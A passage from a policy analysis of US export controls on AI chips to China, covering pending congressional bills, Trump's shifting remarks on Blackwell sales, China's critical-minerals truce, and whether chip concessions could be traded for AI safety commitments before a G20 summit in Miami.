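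Other bills go further. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the SAFE Chips Act would keep existing restrictions in place for 30 months, and that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January. A column in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, argued that the pending measures would write the controls into law, so that no president could use them as a bargaining chip.

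Such laws would make it harder to trade chips for safety commitments, but they could make a modest safety agreement easier. If Beijing believed that Trump could not let it buy better chips, it would have less reason to delay an agreement in the hope that he would. Congress could also make a US promise to ease the controls more reliable by writing an exchange into law, but none of the main pending bills does that.

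Trump's remarks give Beijing little to rely on. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that during the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News he might allow Blackwell sales in "two years or three years", once better chips had replaced them. Two years would be November 2028, two months before his term ends, and three years would leave the decision to his successor. An 18-month ban passed this December could expire in mid-2028, so it would not prevent sales on that timetable. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reports that by 3 December he was saying China should not get access to Blackwell technology, though he may have meant only for now.

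### Whether Washington could promise not to tighten

A promise not to tighten the controls would let the United States keep the existing ones, but it would be even harder to keep. Beijing thinks it already had a similar promise. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said the new restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents, which Hindustan Times interpreted as a reference to the trade truce. Washington does not appear to have accepted that the truce ruled out new controls.

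China nevertheless kept to the truce. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 10 January 2027, when the rest of the truce also ends. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI from affecting the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips went further. China could therefore enforce an agreement not to tighten the controls by cutting off minerals if Washington broke it. The same threat could endanger a safety agreement if the two agreements were linked.

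According to Global Times, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Huang's testimony two days later gave supporters of tightening more evidence. A president could not sensibly promise to ignore newly discovered smuggling, so a promise not to tighten controls would need an exception for enforcement. Beijing would worry that Washington could use the exception to justify almost any new rule.

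Two weeks before Xi was due in Miami for the next summit, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US trade representative also took a harder line, warning American companies about growing legal risks in China. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, quotes a former official who found it unusual that the Treasury and Commerce departments had not taken part. The official thought the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's control of critical minerals.

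As of early December, neither government had announced an exchange of chips for safety commitments. Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that Beijing sensed "there might be a storm coming" as Democrats prepared to press for stricter controls.

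Trump could still make some useful promises in Miami without Congress. He could order officials not to use AI incident notices as evidence in export cases, except where a company had deliberately caused the incident. He could also agree to give Beijing notice before new chip rules, or to avoid issuing them in the days before an AI meeting, as Xiao asked. A successor could cancel any of these promises, but Beijing would lose little because it would not have given up its own chips or accepted limits on its models in return.
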